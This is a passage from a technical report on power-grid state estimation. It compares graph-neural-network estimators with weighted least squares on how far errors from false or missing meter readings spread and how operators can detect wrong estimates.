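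Suppose the readings show that the load at bus 3 has doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. Either it really has, or the readings are false and the load is still 0.15. An estimator that trusts the readings returns 0.30, which is wrong by 0.15 if they are false. One that trusts history returns 0.15, which is wrong by the same amount if the load has really doubled. A compromise of 0.225 is wrong by 0.075 in both cases. For any estimate x,

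|x − 0.15| + |x − 0.30| ≥ 0.15

so reducing the error in one case below a certain point increases it in the other. This holds for every estimator that has only these readings, however it was trained.

History can still improve the average result if false readings are common enough. Suppose the load really doubles for one hour a year, while false readings showing the same thing occur for one hour in a hundred years. About 99% of the readings that show a doubled load are then correct, so an estimator that distrusts them will usually be wrong. The frequency of such attacks is unknown, so the training data can't show how much to trust history. That also depends on how harmful a mistake would be, because operators especially need an accurate estimate when the load is unusually high or a line is out.

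The 2025 experiments by Falas's team suggest that the benefit of their physics-informed network shrinks in unfamiliar conditions. They trained networks on data from a generator shutdown and tested them with a higher system load. The physics-informed network's error was 23.5% lower than the plain network's when the load rose by about 9%, but only 8% lower when it rose by about 18%. These relative figures don't show how large the errors were. A more direct test would present the same readings twice, once as false data and once as a genuine state, and report both errors.

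History is no help if the false state is an ordinary one, as when all the meters repeat yesterday's readings.

The estimator needs other information to distinguish the states. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes looking for a lack of normal meter noise in false data generated by neural networks. Protecting some of the meters, as described earlier, is more direct. If bus 2 consumes 0.15, a protected meter at P13 would read about 0.15 when the load at bus 3 is 0.15 and about 0.25 when it is 0.30, a difference of ten standard deviations of normal noise.

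## Whether errors stay near the affected meters

Most of the errors in the previous sections are averages over a whole grid, so they don't show where the estimate is wrong. Location matters because if a failed substation spoils only the estimates around it, operators can still rely on the rest. Kundacina and colleagues report that missing and altered readings caused local errors in their 2022 factor-graph network but had no effect on the results elsewhere.

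The claim that errors stay near the affected meters covers both how far an error can spread and how large it is within that range. The network's structure limits the distance but not the size.

### How far a reading can reach

Messages in a graph neural network cross one edge per layer, so after K layers the estimate at a bus depends only on nodes within K edges of it. On a plain factor graph, a message crosses two edges to get from one bus to the next, because it must pass through the node for a measurement that involves both buses.

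Suppose a long row of numbered buses has a PMU at every bus, which measures the voltage there and the current on each adjoining line. With four layers, the estimate for bus 10 depends on the following nodes:

- **One edge away:** readings whose equations contain the voltage at bus 10. They come from the PMUs at buses 9, 10 and 11.
- **Two edges away:** the voltage nodes of buses 9 and 11.
- **Three edges away:** readings that involve those two voltages. The farthest come from the PMUs at buses 8 and 12.
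- **Four edges away:** the voltage nodes of buses 8 and 12, which contain no readings.

With four layers, a measurement can therefore affect estimates up to two hops away, and with K layers, up to K/2 hops, rounded up. The PMU at bus 13 has no effect on the estimate at bus 10, however wrong its readings are.

Kundacina's team gives the same formula for the network with extra edges between unknowns, but those edges lengthen the reach by letting a message cross a whole line in one layer. A current reading from the PMU at bus 14 can reach the voltage node of bus 13 in the first layer and that of bus 10 in the fourth, so the reach is four hops.

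Injection meters extend the reach further, because an injection equation contains the bus and all its neighbours. If every bus in the row has an injection meter, four layers reach three hops on the plain graph and seven with the extra edges. The 2022 network had both injection meters and extra edges, so its reach may have covered most of the 30-bus test grid. If its errors stayed near the affected meters, that would then be mainly because of what it learned, not the distance limit.

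### Tests with neighbouring meters missing

Kundacina's team tested the loss of neighbouring readings three times. The earliest test is in Kundacina, Cosovic and Vukobratovic (2022), *State Estimation in Electric Power Systems Leveraging Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced the PMU version of the network. The mean squared errors were:

| Network | Readings removed | All readings present | After removal |
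|---|---|---|---|
| PMU network, 2022 | Two neighbouring PMUs (eight phasors) | 0.0000105 | 0.00138 |
| Network for SCADA and PMU readings, 2022 | Five readings at two adjacent buses | 0.0000123 | 0.000149 |
| PMU network, 2023 | Two neighbouring PMUs (eight phasors) | 0.0000025 | 0.00345 |

The error grew about 130-fold, 12-fold and 1,400-fold. The clean error in the second row is for the 30-bus grid, but the paper doesn't name the grid it used for the removal test.

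These averages don't show where the errors were. An increase to 0.000149 could mean a typical error of 0.012 at all 30 buses, or of about 0.045 at two buses and almost none elsewhere. The evidence that errors stay local is a plot of one test sample in each paper. In the 2023 plot, the two buses without readings had large errors, some of their neighbours also deviated, and the estimates for the other buses were close to the reference.

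If that plot is typical, the local errors were very large. After the 2023 network lost two of its ten PMUs, its squared error for the whole grid was higher than the roughly 0.0027 that the historical average would have given. If all of that error came from six buses, the typical error there would be about 0.13 per unit, enough to make those estimates useless.

With all readings present, the newer PMU network was four times as accurate as the older one, but when each lost two PMUs, the newer network's error was 2.5 times the older one's. The papers may have removed different PMUs, so the comparison isn't strict, but it still shows that accuracy under normal conditions is a poor guide to the size of a local error.

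The same weakness appears with gross errors. In the outlier tests described earlier, Kundacina and colleagues found that the very large deviations occurred within the network's reach of the false reading.

A better test would place the same fault at many points in the grid and report the average and largest errors at each number of hops from the fault. No one appears to have published such a test for a learned estimator.

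### Designs without a distance limit

Most of the other learned estimators in this report have no distance limit:

| Design | Possible reach of one reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-graph network with PMUs and four layers | Two hops, or four with extra edges | Messages cross one edge per layer |
| Feed-forward network | Whole grid | Each layer combines all its inputs |
| Graph transformer such as MxGPS | Whole grid | Each layer includes attention between all pairs of buses |
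| Unrolled solver with dense matrices | Whole grid | The learned matrices can connect any reading to any voltage |
| Pretrained table models | Whole grid | Each prediction uses all readings, and a network-wide calculation then combines the predicted angle differences |
| Network with an embedded WLS solver | Whole grid | The WLS solution couples all buses |

MxGPS, the model of Papaioannou and colleagues, also passes messages between neighbouring buses, but a single attention layer is enough to remove the limit.

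The pretrained models can also spread errors through the way they compute angles. Jolotia and Pareek predict the angle difference across each line because predicting the angles directly gave errors 1.1 to 1.9 times as large. On a radial feeder, the angle at a bus is the sum of the differences along its only path from the reference bus, so an error of 0.01 radians in one difference shifts the angle at every bus beyond that line by 0.01 radians. On a meshed grid, least squares divides the error among several paths.

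If a network's structure doesn't limit how far errors spread, the spread depends on what the network learned. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) comes closest to measuring this, using a network with an explicit, learned function of distance. With 90% of the measurements available, the influence of other buses on a voltage estimate fell gradually with distance on a 144-bus grid. On a 248-bus grid, only immediate neighbours had a meaningful influence. But in a variant that also used edge data, influence stayed roughly constant up to 49 hops, the largest distance in that grid.

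The paper treats this long range as an advantage, which grows with more measurements. The same connections could also carry a false reading across the grid. The study measured influence, not the error after a fault, so it doesn't show how much harm a false reading would do.

### How errors spread in weighted least squares

The linear WLS estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

Each row of H has nonzero entries only for the unknowns near one meter, so the gain matrix HᵀR⁻¹H consists mostly of zeros. Its inverse is generally not sparse, so a reading can affect the estimate at every bus, although the effect may become very small with distance.

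In a row of buses, the error from one bad meter fades quickly with distance. Suppose each bus has an angle meter, each line has a flow meter and a susceptance of 1, and all meters are equally precise. If one angle reading is wrong by 0.10 radians, the WLS estimate is off by 0.045 radians at that bus. This error is multiplied by 0.38 with each hop, falling to 0.017 one hop away, 0.0065 two hops away and 0.0025 three hops away.

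If the angle meters are ten times less precise than the flow meters, the same false reading causes an error of only 0.005 at its own bus. But each hop now reduces the error by just 10%, so it takes 23 hops to fall to a tenth. In a long row like this one, the factor per hop is

(√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1)

where κ is the condition number of the gain matrix, about 5 in the first case and 401 in the second. Errors therefore travel farther when the gain matrix is closer to singular.

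When only the reference bus has a known angle and each line has one flow meter, the error doesn't fade with distance. A flow reading that is wrong by 0.10 shifts the estimated angle of every bus beyond that meter by 0.10, and the residuals remain zero because each reading is critical.

Pasqualetti, Carli and Bullo (2011), in *Distributed Estimation via Iterative Projections with Application to Power Network Monitoring*, proved a more general result for linear estimation. They divided a grid into regions and showed that the influence of one region's readings on another is at most

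C × q^(h/2 + 1)

where h is the distance between the regions, and C and q depend on the measurement matrix. Since q is less than 1, the bound shrinks exponentially with distance, but the decline can be very slow if q is close to 1. In a simulated 400-bus lattice with 16 control centres, each centre had a good estimate of its own region before information from the farthest regions arrived.

The team also falsified one injection reading by up to about 10% of the normal injection on a 118-bus grid with five control areas. Only the area with the false reading had a residual above the alarm threshold. Detection was therefore local in this test, but the team falsified only one reading and didn't report the error at each bus.

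*Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs* (2021) extends the idea to a broad class of nonlinear optimisation problems on graphs. It shows that the effect of changing the data at one node decays exponentially with distance. However, sensitivity describes the response to small changes, and a gross error could make a nonlinear estimator converge to a different solution.

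Some experiments nevertheless show WLS errors spreading widely. In *Distributed Power System State Estimation Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Park, Gama and colleagues (2023) distorted the readings at four buses of a 57-bus grid. Their map shows WLS errors throughout the grid, while their graph network's errors remain near the four buses. Each of the graph network's three layers combines data from up to two hops away, so a reading can affect estimates up to six hops away.

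The map is consistent with errors that fade slowly. Its colours show the logarithm of the error, which makes small errors visible. The test used only readings of voltage magnitudes and power injections, and errors in injection readings spread easily. On a radial feeder with no other power meters, an error of 0.10 in the injection at the far end makes the estimated flow wrong by 0.10 on every line back to the reference bus.

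The comparison also favours the learned estimator. Park's team generated the data by choosing each bus's voltage independently, with angles that had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The network could therefore learn a forecast for every angle, which limits the spread of errors much as the angle meters do in the row of buses. WLS received no such forecast. In a real grid, neighbouring angles tend to change together, so the network might not limit the spread as well. On clean readings from this grid, the network's error was 0.0393, compared with 0.0243 for WLS.

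Park and colleagues cite the learned coefficients as evidence that nearby buses have more influence. But the coefficients don't fall steadily with distance in the first layer of the network they examined, where the average was 0.155 for a bus's own data, 1.100 after one exchange with neighbours and 0.658 after two. The coefficients also don't measure influence directly, because each exchange multiplies the data by the electrical properties of the lines as well.

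### Containment in robust classical estimators

Classical estimators can confine errors to part of the grid without a fixed distance limit. Jin, Lavaei and colleagues proved conditions under which this happens in *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation*. They considered a region in which all the readings may be wrong. Nobody can recover the state inside the region from those readings, so the aim is to keep the estimate correct outside it.

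The method describes the state by the squared voltage magnitude at each bus and the products of the voltages at the two ends of each line, which makes the power equations linear. It then estimates these variables and the gross errors together, removes the readings it identifies as bad, and calculates the voltages from the remaining readings.

A robust estimator of this kind limits the influence of each reading. Each line on the boundary has a vulnerability index, which measures how much of that maximum influence the correct readings need to balance the wrong ones. If one wrong reading and two correct ones bear equally on an unknown at the boundary, each correct reading needs half of the maximum, so the index is 0.5. With only one correct reading, that reading would need all of it, and the index would be 1.

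Jin's team proved that if the index is below 1 for every line leading out of the region, the program rejects no correct readings. Once it removes the region, it recovers the state of the rest of the grid. In a simulated example with a whole zone of false readings, ordinary nonlinear least squares produced errors above 0.002 throughout the grid, while the robust method kept them within the zone.

The condition fails for many lines, even with a full set of meters at every bus and on every line. Jin's team calculated the index for synthetic versions of the three US grids. A stronger version of the method adds constraints that exclude some physically impossible values:

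| Synthetic grid | Buses | Vulnerable lines, basic method | Vulnerable lines, with constraints | Buses from which an error could escape, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,000 | 38% | 30% | 42% |
| Western | 10,000 | 47% | 40% | 49% |
| Eastern | 70,000 | 49% | 41% | 48% |

An error won't necessarily cross a vulnerable line, since "vulnerable" means only that the proof gives no guarantee there. With only voltage and flow meters, the method could locate scattered false readings almost everywhere in the Texas grid. Adding injection meters made many more lines vulnerable, because an injection reading involves every line at its bus and one false reading can affect them all.

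The proof also covers some errors in the grid model. A wrong line status acts like gross injection errors at both ends of the line, and the method can contain the error if the surrounding lines are robust enough.

Coordinated false data present a harder problem. If all the readings inside a zone are consistent with each other, the only contradiction is at its boundary, and the estimator can't determine which side is wrong. Jin's team resolved this by assuming that some meters inside the zone were secure. A graph network with a short reach can protect distant estimates without determining which side is wrong, but its estimates on both sides of the boundary may be wrong.

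### The cost of a short reach

An estimator that prevents a false reading from affecting distant buses also prevents a correct reading from improving estimates at those buses. This is a particular problem for voltage angles, which depend on the whole path to the reference bus.

Suppose the row of buses has only flow meters, with bus 0 as the reference, and the flow on each line varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The angle at bus 10 depends on the flows on ten lines. A neural network with a two-hop reach has readings for only the nearest two lines and must use the training average for the other eight, so its typical error is about 0.085 radians. WLS uses all ten readings and has a typical error of 0.032 radians. Nearby PMUs would largely solve this problem, since they measure angles directly.

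Limiting the spread of angle errors can also create flow errors. If the flow reading between buses 5 and 6 is too high by 0.10, WLS shifts every angle beyond that line by the same amount, so only that line's flow is wrong. A learned network with a short reach leaves the distant angles on both sides unchanged. The flows between two distant buses add up to their angle difference, so if the network wrongly raises the flow on one line by 0.10, it must also wrongly lower the flows on other lines by a total of 0.10.

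The extra edges in Kundacina's networks let errors travel farther, but they reduced the squared error of the 2022 PMU network from 0.082 to 0.032 when 49 of the 50 phasors were missing.

Afrasiabi, Allahmoradi and Liang, in *Robust Decentralized Distribution System State Estimation via Message-Aware Graph Network*, measured how limiting communication between areas of a distribution grid affects estimation error. Cutting the message rounds from four to one raised the average error from 0.92% to 1.35% on a 123-bus feeder and from 1.04% to 1.55% on a 906-bus feeder. With two rounds, the errors were 1.05% and 1.00% respectively, so most of the improvement over one round came from adding the second.

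Dividing the 123-bus feeder into ten small areas instead of five larger ones similarly raised the error from 0.94% to 1.17%. These tests measure how much distant information improves accuracy under normal conditions, but not how far a false reading would spread after one, two or four rounds.

### Local errors with wide effects

An estimation error confined to one bus or line can still lead automatic generation control, optimal power flow or reactive power dispatch to change equipment settings far away. Optimal power flow chooses settings that minimise cost or another objective within the grid's limits. In *Optimal Power Flow with State Estimation In the Loop for Distribution Networks* (2020), the estimator is part of the control loop.

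Suppose line 1–3 of the three-bus grid carries 0.20, its maximum, but the estimate is 0.25. To remove the apparent overload, the control program moves 0.075 of generation from bus 1 to bus 3. This lowers the flow on line 1–3 by 0.05 and the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 by 0.025 each. An error in one estimated flow has changed the output of two generators and the flow on every line, and has probably raised the cost of generation.

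The opposite error is more dangerous. If the line carries 0.25 but the estimate is 0.20, the program doesn't act. The overloaded line may eventually trip, and its power then moves to other lines, which could also become overloaded.

A false voltage can have similar effects. The unnecessary tap changes described earlier followed from the estimated voltage at one bus, but each tap change alters the voltage at every bus the transformer supplies. The estimator may report those new voltages correctly, so accurate estimates at distant buses don't show that the original error was harmless.

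In electricity markets, a wrong flow estimate can make a line appear full and change prices at many buses. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) notes that false data are often localised but can still cause significant economic damage.

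## How an operator could tell that a learned estimate is wrong

An operator can check a learned estimate only indirectly, because nobody knows the true state of a working grid. The available checks compare the estimate with the current readings, the grid's equations, past errors or another program's result, and each misses some errors.

### Residuals of a learned estimate

The simplest check calculates what each meter would read if the estimate were correct, and compares those values with the actual readings. It needs a grid model with up-to-date switch positions, and it works with any learned estimator. But the chi-square threshold from classical estimation doesn't apply, because the chi-square distribution describes the smallest possible J, and WLS chooses the state that gives that value. A network that maps readings directly to a state doesn't minimise the residuals "in any sense", according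 to *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability*.

In a linear model, the value of J for any estimate x̂ is

J(x̂) = J_min + δᵀGδ

where J_min is the WLS minimum for the same readings, δ is the difference between x̂ and the WLS estimate, and G is the gain matrix. On an observable grid, the second term is zero only if the two estimates agree. A learned estimate can therefore have a larger J than WLS even when it is closer to the true state.

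Suppose a network on the three-bus grid returns the WLS value for θ₂, but its θ₃ scatters around the WLS value with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. With healthy readings, J then averages 5 instead of 2, and the classical threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm on about 14% of snapshots instead of 1%. To get back to 1%, the operator has to run the network on many clean snapshots, record J each time and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed, which here would be about 22.

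The higher threshold makes the test less sensitive. Without noise, WLS with a threshold of 9.21 detects an error in P12 larger than about 0.037. If the network responds to the false reading as WLS does, the threshold of 22 raises that limit to about 0.058. The clean snapshots also need to cover the conditions the network will run in. In unfamiliar conditions δ grows, and the test may raise an alarm even when every meter is working correctly. That alarm is still useful because the estimate is probably wrong, but the operator can't tell whether to suspect the meters or the network.

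An operator can separate the two cases by running WLS on the same readings. If J_min is high, the readings are inconsistent with each other or with the grid model. If J_min is normal and the second term is large, the readings are consistent but the learned estimate doesn't fit them. A control room could make this comparison every minute or so and use the learned estimator for the PMU readings that arrive in between.

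A learned estimator that ignores a false reading can make the faulty meter easier to find. If P12 reads 0.10 too high and the estimator still returns −0.10 and −0.20, the whole error appears in the residual of P12 and the other residuals are zero. Weighted least squares would leave two thirds of the error in that residual and spread the rest over other meters.

When false data are coordinated, the residuals stay normal if the learned estimate fits the false data, but become large if it stays near the true state. For example, if all three flow meters read 50% too high and the estimator still returns −0.10 and −0.20, J is 150. But a real 50% rise in the load at bus 3 would trigger the same alarm if the estimates stayed the same. The test also misses any error at a bus whose state affects none of the available readings.

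### Power balance at empty buses

Some buses have no load or generation, so the power flowing into them must equal the power flowing out. An operator can check this without any meter there. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* calculated the imbalance that different estimates implied at such buses, on a 43-bus feeder with 35 of them and a 258-bus feeder with 134:

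| Estimator | Mean imbalance, 43 buses | Largest, 43 buses | Mean imbalance, 258 buses | Largest, 258 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN trained on true states | 66.8 kW | 572 kW | 63.9 kW | 1,140 kW |
| Network with a physics penalty | 3.9 kW | 36.5 kW | 6.4 kW | 134 kW |
| WLS | 0.0009 kW | 0.008 kW | 0.001 kW | 0.007 kW |
| Hard-constrained network | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

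On the smaller feeder, the GNN's voltage errors were only 0.0011 to 0.0015 per unit, but its line loading errors were 86% to 90%, which makes it useless for finding overloaded lines. Although the voltages looked plausible, an operator who checked the power imbalance would have detected the problem.

The check can't detect a wrong state that satisfies the equations, and it is useless for an estimator that enforces the balance, because such an estimator always passes. An estimate can also balance perfectly and still be inaccurate if the grid model is wrong. In the paper, assigning five of the smaller feeder's seven single-phase customers to the wrong phase raised the hard-constrained network's median voltage error by a factor of up to 4.6, though only to about 0.33 volts. Errors of 20% in the line impedances had almost no effect.

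### Labels for measured and inferred values

Observability analysis can run alongside a learned estimator and label each bus as measured or inferred. A list of critical measurements would also show the operator which measured values can't be checked against other readings.

A plain "measured" label doesn't show whether the operator can check the readings against each other. On the three-bus grid, the label would be the same whether all four meters were working, so that the operator can locate a bad reading, or only P13 and P23 were, so that the operator can't use either meter to confirm the other.

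A learned estimate provides a weak check on critical measurements, which WLS cannot check. The estimate from a model that has learned the usual loads may differ from such a reading. The difference shows that the reading is unusual, which could be because of either a faulty meter or a real change in load.

### Starting WLS from the learned estimate

Operators can also use a learned estimate as the starting guess for WLS. Kundacina and colleagues cite an earlier feed-forward network trained for this purpose on distribution grids. If the readings determine the state and WLS converges to its usual solution, the network affects only the number of iterations. The final residuals then follow the usual distribution, so the chi-square and largest-normalised-residual tests work with their normal thresholds. These tests still miss some errors, including those in critical measurements and those caused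 by coordinated false data.

An operator can also check δ from the formula above, the distance between the starting guess and the final solution, with no extra computation. A large δ means either that the network is wrong or that bad readings have pulled the WLS solution away from a good guess. If J is normal, the network is more likely to be wrong.

*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network* notes that in designs of this kind, a poor starting guess can slow WLS down or make it diverge. If it diverges, the operator has a learned estimate but no classical one, and should treat the divergence as a warning. Solvers that stop after a fixed number of iterations, such as the three-iteration solver embedded in the hard-constrained network, may not reach the minimum of J, so their thresholds again have to come from clean data.

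The method also doesn't solve the problem of missing readings. If only P12 and P21 are available, the result may look like a WLS estimate even though its value for bus 3 comes entirely from the neural network.

In a test of a simplified hard-constrained network on the 43-bus feeder, the neural network alone had a voltage error of 0.0047 per unit. The error fell to 0.0020 when a solver used the network's output as its starting guess, and to 0.0018 when the solver also weighed that output against the readings. Most of the improvement therefore came from running a solver on the current readings.

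### Uncertainty ranges

A label can't distinguish a good inference from a poor one, but an uncertainty range can. The hard-constrained network calculates such ranges by combining the uncertainty of its provisional state with that of the meters. Leaving aside the exact power-balance constraints, the variances and covariances of the final estimate are approximately

(P⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹

where P holds the variances and covariances of the provisional state. When a meter fails, its row drops out of H and the range widens.

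Suppose, as before, that the loads at buses 2 and 3 each average 0.15 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. If P contains exactly this variation, the formula gives θ₃ a standard deviation of 0.008 with all four meters and 0.015 with P12 alone. The 95% range therefore widens from about ±0.015 to ±0.030, which is much more informative to the operator than the word "inferred".

The range is only as reliable as P, however. If the load at bus 3 doubles to 0.30 while P12 is the only live meter, P12 reads 0.20. The best estimate for ordinary conditions is then θ₃ = −0.183, with a 95% range from −0.213 to −0.153, but the true value is −0.25. The range is no wider than on a normal day because its width depends on which meters work and not on their readings. Coordinated false data cause a similar error because they shift the estimate without widening the range.

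Under ordinary noise, the hard-constrained network's ranges for voltage magnitude contained the true value about as often as they should. The paper also reports a score that is lower when ranges are narrow and correct, and that equals the absolute error when an estimator gives a single value. On a 122-bus grid, the score was 0.0010 to 0.0011 under normal and heavy-tailed noise, but 0.0045 under noise with two peaks. The paper attributes the increase to the two peaks. But both peaks were above zero, so the readings were too high on average, and this bias may explain part of the increase.

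The paper doesn't report coverage under false data or for different shares of lost meters. Average coverage could also be high even if coverage is low at the buses without meters. If five sixths of the buses had 99% coverage and the rest had 75%, the average would still be 95%.

Other methods estimate uncertainty from the neural network. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, and disagreement among their estimates serves as a warning. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Both methods can fail if the training data has a gap. In the earlier example, bus 2 never had a load during training, so all the networks in an ensemble would give the same wrong angle once a load appeared there.

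Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a range around each new estimate, and it works with any estimator. In its "split" form, the operator keeps some snapshots out of training and records the estimator's error on each. With 99 of these snapshots, the 95th smallest error gives a range that contains the true value for a new snapshot at least 95% of the time, if the new snapshot comes from the same conditions. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) applied this method to a simulated system controlled by a neural network, and most test trajectories stayed well within the predicted ranges.

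Losing meters breaks the condition behind this guarantee. If the operator had set the ±0.015 range with all four meters working, it would contain the true θ₃ only about 67% of the time when P12 is the only meter left. The operator can correct the range by hiding the lost meters' readings in the stored snapshots and recalculating the errors, which is quick if the estimator accepts gaps. This correction does not work for an attack, because past errors contain no information about readings chosen to mislead the estimator.

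The guarantee also holds only on average over all snapshots. The ranges could miss the true state in every hour of unusually high load and still meet their 95% target over a year. Field data don't include the true state, so a utility would probably use WLS estimates in its place. The ranges would then cover the WLS estimates, including any systematic error in them.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves in advance what a network can do for a whole range of inputs, whereas the methods described so far judge each estimate when it arrives. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, describe their work as the first to apply formal verification to power systems. They represented each ReLU neuron with an on-off variable, as Azimian's team later did for a state estimator. A network of N neurons therefore has up to 2ᴺ on-off combinations to search.

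Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe and did not estimate a state. For a 162-bus grid, they used a network with 400 neurons in four layers, and the program had found no answer after 50 minutes. After they removed 80% of the network's weights and retrained it, the program answered the same question in 22 seconds, and the network remained more than 99% accurate.

Verification software for graphics processors has since made it possible to check larger problems. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) checked a network of 1,000 neurons that sets generator outputs on a 300-bus grid. They let every load vary by up to 25% and tested whether any of 68 generators could exceed its limit. The software found a violation of the actual limits in under 6 seconds. After the team raised the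 limits by 20%, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible. A general-purpose solver hadn't finished after an hour.

The verified state estimators are much smaller. The network that Azimian and colleagues checked on a 34-node feeder had 60 neurons. They kept it small by rescaling the outputs of each layer during training, a technique called batch normalisation. Without it, they needed about 4,000 neurons for similar accuracy. The method is less suited to the factor-graph network of Kundacina's team, which calculates its attention weights with an exponential function that on-off variables can't represent exactly.

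The guarantee from Azimian's team covers only normal PMU errors, but the same type of calculation could cover a lost meter by letting that meter's input take any plausible value. In the three-bus formula θ₃ = (−P12 − 2 × P13 − P23) / 3, varying P13 between 0 and 0.30 can change θ₃ by up to 0.20. An operator could calculate such limits for every meter in advance to see which losses the network tolerates. The limits would show how wrong an estimate could be if the assumptions hold, but not whether today's estimate is right.

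### Detectors of false data

Researchers have also trained separate networks to detect false readings before they reach the estimator. These detectors need no new equipment and often perform very well in tests. But Li and colleagues found that small, crafted changes to the readings can mislead the detectors too, and that three standard defences didn't solve the problem.

A detector may also miss kinds of false data that were not in its training set. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, from October 2026, trained three types of detector on conventional coordinated false data and tested them on synthetic readings, which neural networks had generated from past readings without a grid model. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of false data caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The detectors scored at least 0.96 on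 the kind of data they had trained on, but between 0 and 0.69 on the synthetic readings. Half of the test snapshots were false, so flagging every snapshot would have scored 0.67.

The paper's alternative uses the weighted least squares (WLS) residuals and needs no examples of false data. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reading for a given situation, not the random noise of each meter, so its synthetic readings fit the grid's equations more closely than real readings do. On a 14-bus grid, the median J (the weighted sum of squared residuals) was 40.2 for real readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the three kinds of synthetic readings. The standard chi-square test flags a snapshot only when J is too high, so it caught at most 5% of the synthetic snapshots, about its false-alarm rate.

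The new test raises an alarm if J is unusually high or low compared with clean snapshots. It caught 89% to 93% of the synthetic snapshots on the 14-bus grid and 99% on a 118-bus grid, with false alarms on about 4% of clean snapshots. Missing noise is easier to detect on the larger grid because it had 356 more readings than unknowns, compared with 41 on the smaller one. On the three-bus grid, which had only two extra readings, J is often close to zero even for clean snapshots.

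Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the meter noise had a different shape or was correlated between meters. General outlier detectors applied to the residuals caught at most 6%, because they flag unusually large deviations and pass very small residuals as normal.

The test has to use WLS residuals because, in a learned estimate, the extra term δᵀGδ can hide the missing noise. The test also can't detect coordinated false data that keep the original meter noise, since these leave J unchanged. The paper doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the test.

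A false-alarm rate of 4% would also burden a control room, because an estimator that runs every five minutes would produce about 12 false alarms a day. If errors in successive snapshots were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every two months. The operator would still detect 70% to 97% of synthetic sequences within their first three snapshots, but only after ten minutes of false estimates.
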